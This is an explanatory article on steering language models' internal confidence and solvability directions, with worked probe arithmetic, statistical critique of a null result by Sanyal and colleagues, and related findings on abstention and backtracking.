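# Does Steering a Language Model's Internal Confidence Change How Accurately It Reasons?

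## Confidence, steering and accuracy: what the experiments change and measure

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in these activations that go with something like confidence. For instance, a pattern may indicate that the model will probably solve the problem it has just read, or that it will say it is sure of an answer. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken these patterns by changing the activations while the model runs, but it is an open question whether this changes how often the model gets problems right. In these experiments, "belief" and "confidence" mean measurable internal states, whether or not the model is conscious.

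If a model reasons better when its internal confidence is raised, a small addition to its activations could improve its accuracy without retraining. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found that such additions barely slowed generation. If it does not, the same technique can make a model seem surer without making it more reliable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) gives the example of a physician who hears that a model is 95% confident in a diagnosis of a kind it gets right 40% of the time.

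The idea that models carry such signals goes back to 2022 and 2023. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that large models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct. Burns and colleagues, and then Azaria and Mitchell, separated true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activations. Li and colleagues soon used similar directions in the activations to push a model towards truthful answers.

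### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a hidden state for each token position, which is a vector of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, this vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. This running sum is called the residual stream, and anything a researcher adds to it at one layer passes on to the layers above.

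A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a hidden state. To build one, researchers collect hidden states from many problems, label each problem (solved or not solved, say) and fit one weight for every number in the vector. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability:

P(solved) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

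Suppose that each hidden state had only two numbers, and that the probe's weights were w = (0.6, 0.8) and b was 0. A problem whose hidden state is h = (1, −2) would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1. σ converts this score to 0.27, so the probe would predict failure.

Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state while the model runs, scaled by a steering strength α:

h' = h + α·v

With v = w and α = 3, the new hidden state is (1 + 1.8, −2 + 2.4) = (2.8, 0.4). Its score is 2 and the probe's output is 0.88, so the probe now predicts success. A negative α would lower the score instead.

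The push in this example changes the hidden state only along w. The hidden state's component along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to w, is 2 both before and after. The probe's output had to rise because the push ran along the probe's own weights. If the same probe reads the same hidden state straight after the push, a higher reading therefore shows only that the addition took place. It doesn't show whether the later layers respond, and sometimes they don't respond usefully. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) could detect one type of failure in medical question answering from hidden states, but none of 29 steering set-ups corrected it.

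Researchers usually get the vector v either from the weights of a trained probe, as in the example, or from a difference of means, which is the average hidden state of one group of examples minus the average of another. If two confident answers gave the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two unsure answers gave (1, 1) and (1, 3), the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and v = (3, −1). Liu found that the two methods can yield different directions from the same data even when both classify about equally well.

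What the vector represents depends on how researchers choose the two groups. Confident answers tend to be correct answers to easy questions, so a careless comparison mixes confidence with correctness and difficulty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used only questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low. Miao and Ungar asked the model each question under 11 framings that called for different levels of confidence, and took the difference within each question, which removes topic and difficulty from the comparison.

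Steering strengths can't be compared directly across papers. Cheng and colleagues measure α in units of the average length of the hidden state at the layer they steer, so α = 1 adds a vector of that length. Kumaran and colleagues scaled their vector to 3% of the average length and then multiplied it by at most 2. Experiments also differ in whether they add the vector at a single token, such as the last token of the problem, before the model starts its solution, or at every token the model generates.

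A large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model, so a careful experiment also runs a random-direction control, repeating the intervention with a random vector of equal length. These interventions require access to the model's activations, so Kumaran and colleagues steered Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, although most of their analysis concerned OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### What researchers mean by belief and confidence

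At least six different quantities go by these names.

| Quantity | What it concerns | How researchers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Solvability belief | Whether this model will solve the problem | A probe on the hidden state, trained on the model's own successes and failures |
| Answerability signal | Whether the problem has a valid answer at all, whoever tries it | A probe trained on sound problems and defective ones |
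| Verbalized confidence | How sure the model claims to be | The number or phrase in its reply |
| Probability of "True" | Whether the model's own finished answer is right | The researcher shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" |
| Token probability | How strongly the model favours one answer over the others | The output probabilities of the answer tokens |
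| Honesty or truth direction | Whether a statement is true, or a reply honest | A direction fitted to contrasting statements or replies |

Papers differ in what they mean by "solvability". In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) use it to mean that a particular model will succeed at a particular problem. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) use it for a property of the problem alone, which may be unsolvable because it lacks a necessary fact or contradicts itself. The two signals should disagree on an olympiad problem that has a valid answer a small model will never find.

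The quantities also differ inside the models. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, got a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated. Both probes worked, but the cosine similarity of their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so these were almost at right angles, like w and (0.8, −0.6) in the two-number example, where a push along one leaves the reading along the other unchanged. An experiment that raises a model's verbalized confidence may therefore not change the internal signal that tracks whether the model is right, and it would then be unsurprising if the experiment found no effect on accuracy.

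The separation is sometimes only partial. Xiros and colleagues compared the direction for a problem being unanswerable with the direction for the model saying it is unanswerable, and found similarities between 0.26 and 0.65 across seven models. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probability and verbalized confidence each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even though verbalized confidence was the poorer predictor of whether the answer was right. They interpret both as partial readings of a richer internal state.

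### Four outcomes of a push

An experiment can look for the effect of steering in four places:

- the belief readout, meaning whatever the researchers use to show that the internal state has changed, such as a probe's output, a stated confidence or a token probability;
- the confidence that the model states;
- its decisions: to answer or abstain, to stop or check again;
- whether its answers are right.

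Steering can change a probe's reading without changing how often the model abstains or answers correctly. Xiros and colleagues shifted the probe readings in a Gemma and a Llama model, but the models still abstained (declined to answer or said the problem could not be solved) at their usual rate at every strength tried. Sanyal and colleagues raised a probe's prediction of success on hard mathematics problems from 0.04 to 0.97, while accuracy stayed at 8.4%.

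Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is correct. A well-calibrated model is right in about 70% of the cases where it claims 70% confidence. If an overconfident model claims 90% confidence but is right half the time, lowering its stated confidence to 50% fixes its calibration without making it right more often. Better calibration is useful, and was Miao and Ungar's goal, but it is not evidence of better reasoning.

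When a model may abstain, changing its confidence also changes which answers count towards its accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. Between the strongest push towards low confidence and the strongest push towards high confidence, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Coverage, the share of questions the model chose to answer, rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Task accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, rose from about 20% to about 50%. Neither change in accuracy shows that the model became better at telling right options from wrong ones, since most of the change came from answering questions it had previously passed over. Task accuracy is the natural measure when a model must answer every question, but when it may abstain, coverage should be reported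 too.

The experiments of Cheng and colleagues come closest to changing the readout, the stated confidence and the decisions without changing correctness. They studied three open reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, that write out a long chain of thought before answering. These models often reach a candidate answer, write "Wait" or "But", and go back to check it, which is called backtracking. Commitment means settling on the answer and ending the reasoning. At each candidate answer, the researchers appended the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. They then computed v as the difference of means between high-confidence and low-confidence points.

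In Olmo 3 32B Think, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, steering at that prompt with α = 1 raised stated confidence by 1.2 points on average, and α = −1 lowered it by 3.5. The rise was smaller partly because the model already rated many answers near the top of the scale. The researchers then let the model continue from a candidate answer in the middle of its reasoning and steered every token it wrote. At α = 0.75, it wrote about 1,900 fewer tokens and restated an answer about six fewer times. At α = −0.25, it wrote about 3,500 more tokens and restated an answer six more times. Accuracy over all the starting points changed by −0.6 percentage points at α = 0.75 and +0.2 at α = −0.25.

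This example has two weaknesses. Stated confidence is also used to measure belief, so the results for confidence and belief rest on one measurement. The effects on confidence and on stopping come from separate tests, which used different steering strengths and vectors fitted on different sets of questions. The result also holds only for moderate steering. At α = 0.75, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B lost 13.6 points of accuracy, though Olmo had no comparable loss at that strength.

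### Two routes from confidence to accuracy

Confidence could affect accuracy by changing when the model stops reasoning. High confidence would lead it to stop at a candidate answer, and low confidence would lead it to recheck its steps. Stopping helps if the model would otherwise have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and hurts if it would have corrected a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues tested this on questions that Olmo sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. When the current candidate was wrong, the model corrected it in 16% of continuations without steering and 11% with steering at α = 0.75. When the candidate was right, the model changed it to a wrong answer in 7% of continuations without steering and 4% with it. Steering therefore prevented both corrections and mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled. In most reasoning traces, stopping earlier would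 make little difference to accuracy, because 84 to 89% of traces across the three models contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed between five and nine times on average.

The other possibility is that confidence changes the quality of each reasoning step, for example by reducing algebra mistakes or improving the choice of method. Steering would have to work this way to make a model reason better, rather than just stop at a better moment. This possibility is harder to test because steering tends to change the length of the reasoning too. A clean test would require an answer to every question, keep the amount of reasoning on each the same, and check whether steering still changed the share of right answers.

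A drop in accuracy doesn't show how steering caused it. When Cheng and colleagues steered Olmo from the first token, at only α = 0.1, its average accuracy across five question sets fell by 2.3 points. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering reduced the loss to 0.7 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. They suspect that early confidence suppresses useful backtracking at pivotal steps, in which case steering would have lowered accuracy by reducing effort. Miao and Ungar found that accuracy fell as they steered verbalized confidence upward in replies where the model both solved the problem and rated its confidence. The added confidence may have disrupted the reasoning, or the steering vector may have encoded something besides confidence.

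Strong steering can also break the model. At α = −0.5, Qwen 3 32B wrote about 14,000 extra tokens on average and lost 41 points of accuracy. Traces at such strengths typically reach the length limit without giving an answer. Steering with a random vector of the same magnitude would show how much of this loss any disturbance of that size would cause. Without that comparison, the loss is weak evidence about confidence.

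## Flipping a model's belief that it can solve a problem

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether changing a model's internal prediction of success affects how many problems it solves. They trained a probe to predict whether the model would solve a given problem before it had written anything. They then pushed the model's hidden state along the direction of the probe's weights until the prediction reversed, and measured the accuracy of the model's answers. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the four kinds of problem, whether they pushed towards success or towards failure.

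### How the experiment worked

The researchers collected 423 mathematics problems that the models had solved and 423 that they had not. Long problems tend to be harder, so a probe could do well by detecting length. To prevent this, the researchers matched the two groups for length and topic. Solved problems averaged 83.2 tokens and unsolved problems 83.1. The researchers also removed questions that only require stating a fact, true-or-false questions, and formulaic exercises such as unit conversions. One solved problem is to find how much of a 15% alcohol solution to mix with a 35% solution to get 250 gallons at 21%. One unsolved problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 divide a²⁵ − a for every integer a.

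The linear probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole problem but has not begun its answer. It predicted the outcome correctly for about 74% of problems, where guessing would give 50%. More flexible classifiers (a support vector machine, boosted decision trees and a small neural network) did no better. Sanyal and colleagues infer that the signal is essentially linear, so they steer with the probe's weights. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers and 846 problems may have been too few for a flexible classifier to find a nonlinear pattern.

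The probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle-to-late layers. The researchers steered at the layer where the probe was most accurate, using the formula from the previous section, h' = h + α·w. They changed the hidden state only at the last prompt token, then let the model write its answer without further steering.

For the main test, the researchers chose problems that the model had failed to solve and that were not in the probe's training data. The probe gave the model a very low probability of success on these problems, and the researchers steered the model towards "solved". For the reverse test, they chose problems that the model had solved and steered it towards "unsolved". They used hard mathematics, coding problems, planning problems, and Knights & Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out which characters always tell the truth and which always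 lie. Each domain had a steering vector made from its own data.

| Problems | Push towards | Probe's probability of success | Accuracy | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Hard | solved | 0.04 → 0.97 | 8.4% → 8.4% | 0.981 |
| Knights & Knaves | solved | 0.11 → 0.95 | 12.6% → 12.8% | 0.952 |
| OpenR1 Coding | solved | 0.08 → 0.96 | 10.9% → 10.8% | 0.991 |
| QwQ Planning | solved | 0.15 → 0.94 | 13.1% → 13.1% | 0.913 |
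| Math-Hard | unsolved | 0.94 → 0.05 | 91.3% → 91.2% | 0.974 |
| Knights & Knaves | unsolved | 0.91 → 0.08 | 89.5% → 89.7% | 0.946 |
| OpenR1 Coding | unsolved | 0.95 → 0.06 | 93.1% → 93.0% | 0.988 |
| QwQ Planning | unsolved | 0.89 → 0.11 | 90.4% → 90.4% | 0.921 |

The largest change in accuracy was 0.2 percentage points. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the belief has no causal effect on competence. They attribute this to a difference in geometry between the model's hidden states when it assesses a problem and when it works out the answer. Their conclusion depends on steering having changed the model's belief and on the accuracy figures being precise enough to rule out an effect, and both are open to doubt.

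### The probe's reading had to flip

As in the earlier two-number example, a push along the probe's own weights must raise its score. For any hidden state h, the new score is:

w·(h + α·w) + b = (w·h + b) + α·‖w‖²

The push adds α·‖w‖² to the score, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This amount is the same for every problem and doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does.

The logit, ln(P/(1 − P)), converts a probability P back into a score. A probability of 0.04 corresponds to a score of −3.2 and 0.97 to 3.5, so the flip on Math-Hard required a rise of about 6.7. This figure is approximate because the table gives averages over many problems. Setting α to 6.7/‖w‖² will produce this flip in any model. The same calculation gives a rise of about 5.0 for the logic puzzles, 5.6 for coding and 4.5 for planning.

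If all the layers above the steered one ignored the part of the hidden state that lies along w, steering would still move the probe's reading at the steered layer from 0.04 to 0.97. The model would compute its answers exactly as before, so its accuracy would not change. These are the results in the table. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that "believes" it will succeed but reasons no better from a model in which w correlates with success but has no influence on anything. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports cases of the second kind, in which concepts were present in the hidden states but did not align with the model's output, so steering them had no effect.

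Sanyal and colleagues defend their choice of the vector w because it is perpendicular to the boundary between "solved" and "unsolved", which they say makes it the purest available form of the belief. Adding w does raise the probe's score more than adding any other vector of the same length, but the model itself may be much more sensitive to some other direction.

The probe also may not be detecting the model's assessment of its own ability. Its 74% success rate shows only that hidden states contain some information about the outcome. One of the two example problems above comes from a school textbook and the other from competition mathematics, and matching for length and topic doesn't remove that difference. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes to predict how difficult competition problems are for people, and in the best models the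 predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human-derived ratings. A probe for success could rely largely on the same information. Pushing hidden states along its weights might then make the model represent a competition problem as a textbook exercise without changing its confidence.

We also learn little from the flip about how far the researchers moved the hidden state. The added vector has length α·‖w‖, which for Math-Hard is 6.7/‖w‖. If ‖w‖ were 2, the vector's length would be about 3.4, and if ‖w‖ were 0.2, it would be about 34. For a hidden state of length 50, that is 7% or 67% of its length. The later layers might absorb the smaller change without any visible effect, while the larger one could disrupt the model. The length of w depends partly on a training setting that penalises large weights, so this setting also affects how far the researchers must move the hidden state.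 Sanyal and colleagues report the setting, but not α, ‖w‖ or the typical length of a hidden state.

### What would show that the belief had changed

Sanyal and colleagues used the same probe to supply the steering vector, select the problems, and measure the effect of steering. An independent readout would help, but they report none: no probe at a later layer, no second probe with different weights, and no question to the model about how confident it was.

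Some readouts are less independent of the push than they appear. Two probes trained to predict the same outcome at the same layer will usually have somewhat similar weights. If their weight vectors had equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push along one vector that raised its probe's score by 6.7 would raise the other's by about 3.3, enough to take a probability from 0.04 to 0.54, again by arithmetic alone. A probe at a later layer has a similar problem. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, so a high reading there could come from the added vector itself.

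A probe reading at a later token would be more convincing, since the researchers added nothing there. If the probe's output rose at the tenth or fiftieth token of the answer, the model must have passed the altered signal on. The model's stated confidence would be better evidence still, because it is behaviour rather than another reading of the hidden state. Researchers could measure it with the confidence prompt that Cheng and colleagues appended to each candidate answer. If steering towards "solved" raised the model's stated confidence from 20% to 80% while accuracy stayed at 8.4%, it would be hard to dispute that the model's belief can change without changing its accuracy.

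Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did part of this check in a related experiment on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for every token. Kirin first confirmed that adding a vector with zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly. The effect grew with strength, reached later hidden states and the output, and lasted about 32 tokens. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing the steering direction, including the weights of a probe for correctness. The outputs changed, but none of the directions consistently changed how often the model succeeded.

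This makes it less likely that the null result occurred because such pushes never reach the rest of the computation. It does not show that the model became more confident, since Kirin measured where the push arrived, not how the model used it. The evaluations were also small. In one, a direction trained by reinforcement learning did no better than a random vector of the same size, but the comparison covered only 12 tasks.

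### One altered token

As a model writes, a mechanism called attention lets it use the hidden states of earlier tokens. The altered state at the last prompt token therefore affects the first word of the answer directly and later words through attention. Only the layers above the steered one can use this altered state. It affects the lower layers only through the words the model has already written.

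The model can also get the original signal from earlier tokens in the prompt, which steering left unchanged. Sanyal and colleagues compared hidden states at different points of the prompt and found that they began to move towards the "solvable" or "unsolvable" group well before the prompt ended. In the main test, steering made one token's hidden state indicate success, but some of the dozens of earlier tokens probably still indicated failure. As the answer grew, the steered token became a smaller share of the tokens the model could attend to.

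A single push at the start would also miss any effect of confidence in the middle of a solution, such as a decision to check a doubtful step. Repeated steering might affect such decisions without improving them. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 3 million parameters to combine six given numbers into a target number, writing out each attempt and each return to an earlier stage. They steered it with directions that distinguish promising from unpromising states or right from wrong final answers. In one comparison, they steered only before the first arithmetic step, before every step, or at still more points. More frequent steering changed more answers, but mainly from right to wrong. The model is thousands of times smaller than those of Sanyal and colleagues, so the finding may not apply to theirs. Still, it suggests that steering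 at a single position is not the only possible reason accuracy failed to improve.

Sanyal and colleagues report no random-direction control. Such a control is most useful when steering changes accuracy, so it would have added little here. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about ±1/64 with w, so a random push of equal length would move the probe's score by about 0.1 instead of 6.7. The probe's reading would stay low, which also follows from the geometry.

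A more informative test would have used a positive control, which is a vector of similar length, applied at the same layer and token, that is already known to change the model's behaviour. Steering of this general type can have large effects. Xiros and colleagues steered a small Qwen model towards "no answer exists", which made it give up on problems it could solve. If the control changed the output and the solvability vector did not, the null result would be evidence about solvability, whereas a failure of both vectors would point to the set-up.

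### Problems near the floor and the ceiling

The researchers tested problems that the model almost always failed (8.4% accuracy) or almost always solved (91.3%). This left plenty of room for steering to raise accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second, but accuracy on such problems is relatively insensitive to steering.

Suppose that greater confidence multiplied the odds of solving a problem, P/(1 − P), by 1.5, where P is the model's success rate. A success rate of 50% would rise to 60%, but one of 8.4% would rise only to 12.1%. If doubt divided the odds by 1.5, a success rate of 91.3% would fall to 87.5%. The same change in odds would therefore shift the success rate by 10 points in the middle of the range but by less than 4 points near either end.

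The observed change could be even smaller because 8.4% is an average. If the model always solved a few of the problems and had no chance on the rest, even a strong effect on its odds wouldn't change the average. A small model can't use a theorem it has never learned, however confident it is. Confidence could matter more where the model knows a suitable method but doesn't always use it or carry it through. Such an effect is easier to detect on problems that the model solves in only some attempts, like those on which Cheng and colleagues tested their steering. A repeat of the solvability experiment could sample each problem 20 times without steering and keep those with between 5 and 15 correct answers.

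### How much precision the figures have

The accuracy figures are hard to evaluate because the paper omits important details. Its introduction and set-up description name different models. The appendix lists Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Mistral Small with 24 billion, but the steering tables do not show which models produced the results or how many problems were used. Sanyal and colleagues do not state how they sampled the answers, so it is unclear whether they used one attempt per problem or several. Even without steering, the model solved 8.4% of the supposedly unsolved problems, so either its answers must have varied between attempts or "unsolved" must mean something other than failure in an earlier attempt by the same model.

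The number of problems matters because it determines the standard error, which measures how far a result would typically vary from one sample of problems to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the share P of n problems that a model answers correctly:

SE = √(P(1 − P)/n)

If the researchers had held out a fifth of the 423 unsolved problems for testing, the test set would have contained about 85 problems. An accuracy of 8.4% would then mean about seven correct answers, and each additional one would add 1.2 percentage points. The standard error would be √(0.084 × 0.916/85) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for a test set of 1,000 problems.

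The difference between two accuracies is less precise than either accuracy alone. If the steered and unsteered answers came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times that of a single accuracy, or 4.3 points with 85 problems and 1.2 points with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so with 85 problems, an observed change of zero would be compatible with a true gain of up to 8 points, which would nearly double the model's accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, steering would have to raise accuracy from 8.4% to about 24% with 85 problems, or to about 12% with 1,000.

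A high p-value doesn't remove this uncertainty. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if steering has no effect. The value of 0.981 for Math-Hard means the observed difference was tiny compared with the noise assumed in the test. In a small sample, noise of that size can easily hide a real, useful effect.

The paper's ± values don't resolve the matter. Accuracy on Math-Hard was 8.4 ± 0.3 before steering and 8.4 ± 0.8 after it. Under Miller's formula, the same accuracy on the same number of problems gives the same standard error, so 0.3 and 0.8 can't both be standard errors computed this way. A standard error of 0.3 would require about 8,500 problems. The ± values may instead describe the variation between repeated runs.

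The p-values are also hard to interpret. On the logic puzzles, accuracy changed by 0.2 ± 0.3 points, with a p-value of 0.952. If 0.3 were the standard error, an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.5. Working backwards from 0.952 gives a standard error of about 3.3 points and a confidence interval from roughly −6 to +7 points. On the planning problems, a change that rounds to 0.0 and a p-value of 0.913 imply a standard error below half a point. Accuracy was similar in the two domains, so both results could come from the same kind of test only if there were more than 40 times as many planning problems as logic puzzles. Even if the change on the logic puzzles was only 0.15 points, which rounds to 0.2, the ratio would have to be about 30 or more.

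All eight p-values are above 0.91. If steering has no effect and the test suits the data, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and eight independent ones would all exceed 0.9 about once in a hundred million tries. The choice of test could explain this pattern. If most answers stayed right or stayed wrong under steering, a test that treats the two conditions as separate samples would greatly overestimate the noise. In that case, the evidence for stable accuracy is stronger than the p-values suggest. The counts of changed answers would settle this, but Sanyal and colleagues do not report them.

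### A test for equal accuracy

It would be better to run each problem with and without steering, then count how many answers change from wrong to right (improved) and from right to wrong (worsened). The change in accuracy is (improved − worsened)/n, where n is the number of problems. When the two counts are similar, Miller's formula for paired differences gives a standard error of about √(improved + worsened)/n, so problems with the same outcome both times add nothing to the noise.

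Nwadike and colleagues used this design with their tiny model. In one condition, steering improved 5 of 256 answers and worsened 4, a change of +0.4 points with a standard error of 1.2 and a 95% interval from −1.9 to +2.7. In another condition, steering improved 3 answers and worsened 7, a change of −1.6 points with an interval from −4.0 to +0.9. Both results are compatible with no effect, though the intervals exclude larger changes.

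To claim that accuracy is the same, researchers also need to define "the same". In an equivalence test, they choose a margin before the experiment, for example 2 points in either direction, and claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely within it. (The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.) Even 2 points is a wide margin on Math-Hard, where it is almost a quarter of the baseline accuracy.

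The number of problems needed depends on how many answers change between correct and incorrect. Suppose steering makes no difference to accuracy on average but changes the outcome on 4% of problems, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The researchers would need about 860 problems for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy with and without steering differs by less than 2 percentage points. If 15% of outcomes changed, they would need about 3,200. Outcomes can change that often even without steering. When a model samples its answers at random and has an accuracy of 8.4%, two ordinary runs can have different outcomes on up to 15% of problems.

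Averaging several answers to each problem reduces this part of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that better statistical analysis of this kind lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that combines paired comparisons with known positive controls, equivalence margins fixed in advance, and a null test between two samples of the same model. In a steering experiment, the null test would compare two unsteered runs to show how many answers change by chance.

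### How far the null result still counts

The preprint has not been revised since it was posted in October 2025, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a reply. The study still has strengths that its presentation obscures.

In the reverse test, the researchers pushed the models towards failure on problems they could solve, and accuracy stayed at 89% or higher in every domain. If the researchers had pushed only towards success, the obvious explanation for the result would have been that the problems were too hard for the models, whatever their confidence. The high accuracy also makes it unlikely that steering damaged the models in some general way.

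The eight comparisons also provide stronger evidence together than separately. Even if each had only 85 problems and the two conditions were treated as separate samples, the average change across all eight would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The observed average, counting changes in the direction of the push as positive, was 0.0. If the push had changed the odds of success by half in every comparison, as in the earlier example, the average would have been about 4.3 points. That is more than two and a half standard errors from the observed average, so the data would be evidence against an effect of that size. This calculation assumes at least 85 problems in each comparison, which the paper does not confirm, and it does not cover problems of intermediate difficulty.

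Lugoloobi and Russell got a contrary result when they used the weights of their human-difficulty probe to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. They measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, at steering strengths from −3 (easier) to +3 (harder). At −3, accuracy rose for problems of every predicted difficulty. Steering towards "harder" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at +1, where accuracy on hard problems rose.

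Part of the gain came from keeping the model from getting stuck repeating itself. In one of Lugoloobi and Russell's examples, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit. When steered towards "easier", it wrote a short solution with some code and gave the correct answer. They found that this steering tended to produce shorter outputs and more code on most questions. If a model often gets stuck this way, breaking the repetition can raise its accuracy without improving its reasoning, and a random vector might do the same.

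Their direction concerns how hard a problem is for people, and they didn't restrict the test to problems the model nearly always fails, so their result is compatible with that of Sanyal and colleagues. But it shows that steering with a probe's weights can change accuracy in a model with a common fault to correct, so the null result can't be a general property of the method.

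## Steering the judgement that a problem has no answer

Sanyal and colleagues steered a prediction of whether the model would solve the problem it had just read, whereas an answerability signal is about whether the problem has an answer. In an experiment by Xiros and colleagues, one problem is to count the licence plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, with the added condition that "the two letters must be the same". No number is correct, and a good response points this out.

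Steering can help or harm a model's responses without changing how well it calculates. It can help on problems that have no answer, where abstaining is the right response, but it does harm if the model starts to abstain on problems it could have solved, which researchers call over-abstention. Xiros and colleagues applied the steering at every token the model wrote, whereas Sanyal and colleagues applied it only at the last token of the prompt.

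### Knowing and saying that a problem is unsolvable

Xiros and colleagues used ReliableMath, a benchmark with 313 solvable problems, from high-school to olympiad level, and 1,102 unsolvable variants that lack a necessary fact or contain a contradiction. They had seven models write solutions and trained two linear probes on the hidden states at 20 evenly spaced tokens of each solution. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable. The verbalization probe predicts whether the response treats it as unsolvable. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged this from the response's text.

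The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Knowledge probe (AUC) | Verbalization probe (AUC) | Cosine similarity of the two | Abstention under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 | unchanged |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.35 | not reported |
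| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 | rose |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.50 | not reported |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.65 | rose |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.61 | not reported |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 | unchanged |

In every model, whether the response treats the problem as unsolvable is easier to read from the hidden states than whether the problem actually is unsolvable. The probes for these two properties can disagree. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the licence-plate question with 1,170, the knowledge probe's score was +0.72 ("unsolvable") and the verbalization probe's was −2.59 ("solved"). On another problem, which required dividing 10 by 0, the model did not give a number, and both scores were positive.

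Calling the first signal "knowledge" overstates what it shows. The probe was trained on the benchmark's labels, so it could partly rely on the awkward phrasing left by deletions and contradictions. It is also weak in Llama, where its AUC of 0.66 means it ranks about a third of pairs in the wrong order. Its score on a single problem is therefore poor evidence of what the model has recognised.

The gap between noticing a defect and abstaining also appears without probes. Gu, Li and colleagues used a judge model to read the reasoning of Qwen3 30B Thinking on questions with missing information (*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, 2026). After ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions, the model's reasoning mentioned the missing information in 77.8% of cases, but the model abstained in only 63.6%. So at least some of the failures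 to abstain happened after the model had detected the problem.

The timing of steering may matter. In the reasoning models that Xiros and colleagues examined, the knowledge signal was readable from the start of the reasoning and stayed fairly flat, while the verbalization signal grew stronger until the final answer. Steering the model as it writes can act while its verdict is still forming.

### Steering Qwen towards "unsolvable"

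Xiros and colleagues steered with the formula

h' = h + m·n·w

where w is a direction of length 1, n is the average length of a hidden state at the steered layer, and m is the strength. Cheng and colleagues measure strength in the same unit. The directions were the knowledge probe's weights, the verbalization probe's weights, and a combination of the two. The researchers tested them on 280 unsolvable problems, where more abstention is better, and 280 solvable ones, where it is worse.

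Steering Qwen3 4B Instruct at high strengths along the verbalization and combined directions raised its abstention rate on the solvable problems from about 1% to roughly 60–80%. An abstention can't count as a correct answer, so accuracy on these problems was at most about 20–40%. Xiros and colleagues don't report accuracy, but it may have been lower still, since some of the remaining answers were probably wrong.

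This is a large effect on accuracy, but it is weak evidence of a change in reasoning, because the model may still have been able to do the mathematics. Under its instructions, the judge counts any response that doesn't conclude "unsolvable" as an attempt to solve the problem, however confused it is. If the researchers used the same judge for the steered responses, the increase came from responses that declared the problem unsolvable, not from garbled text.

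Steering in the opposite direction could reduce false abstentions, but removing all of them would raise accuracy by at most about one percentage point, because the model abstained on only about 1% of solvable problems without steering.

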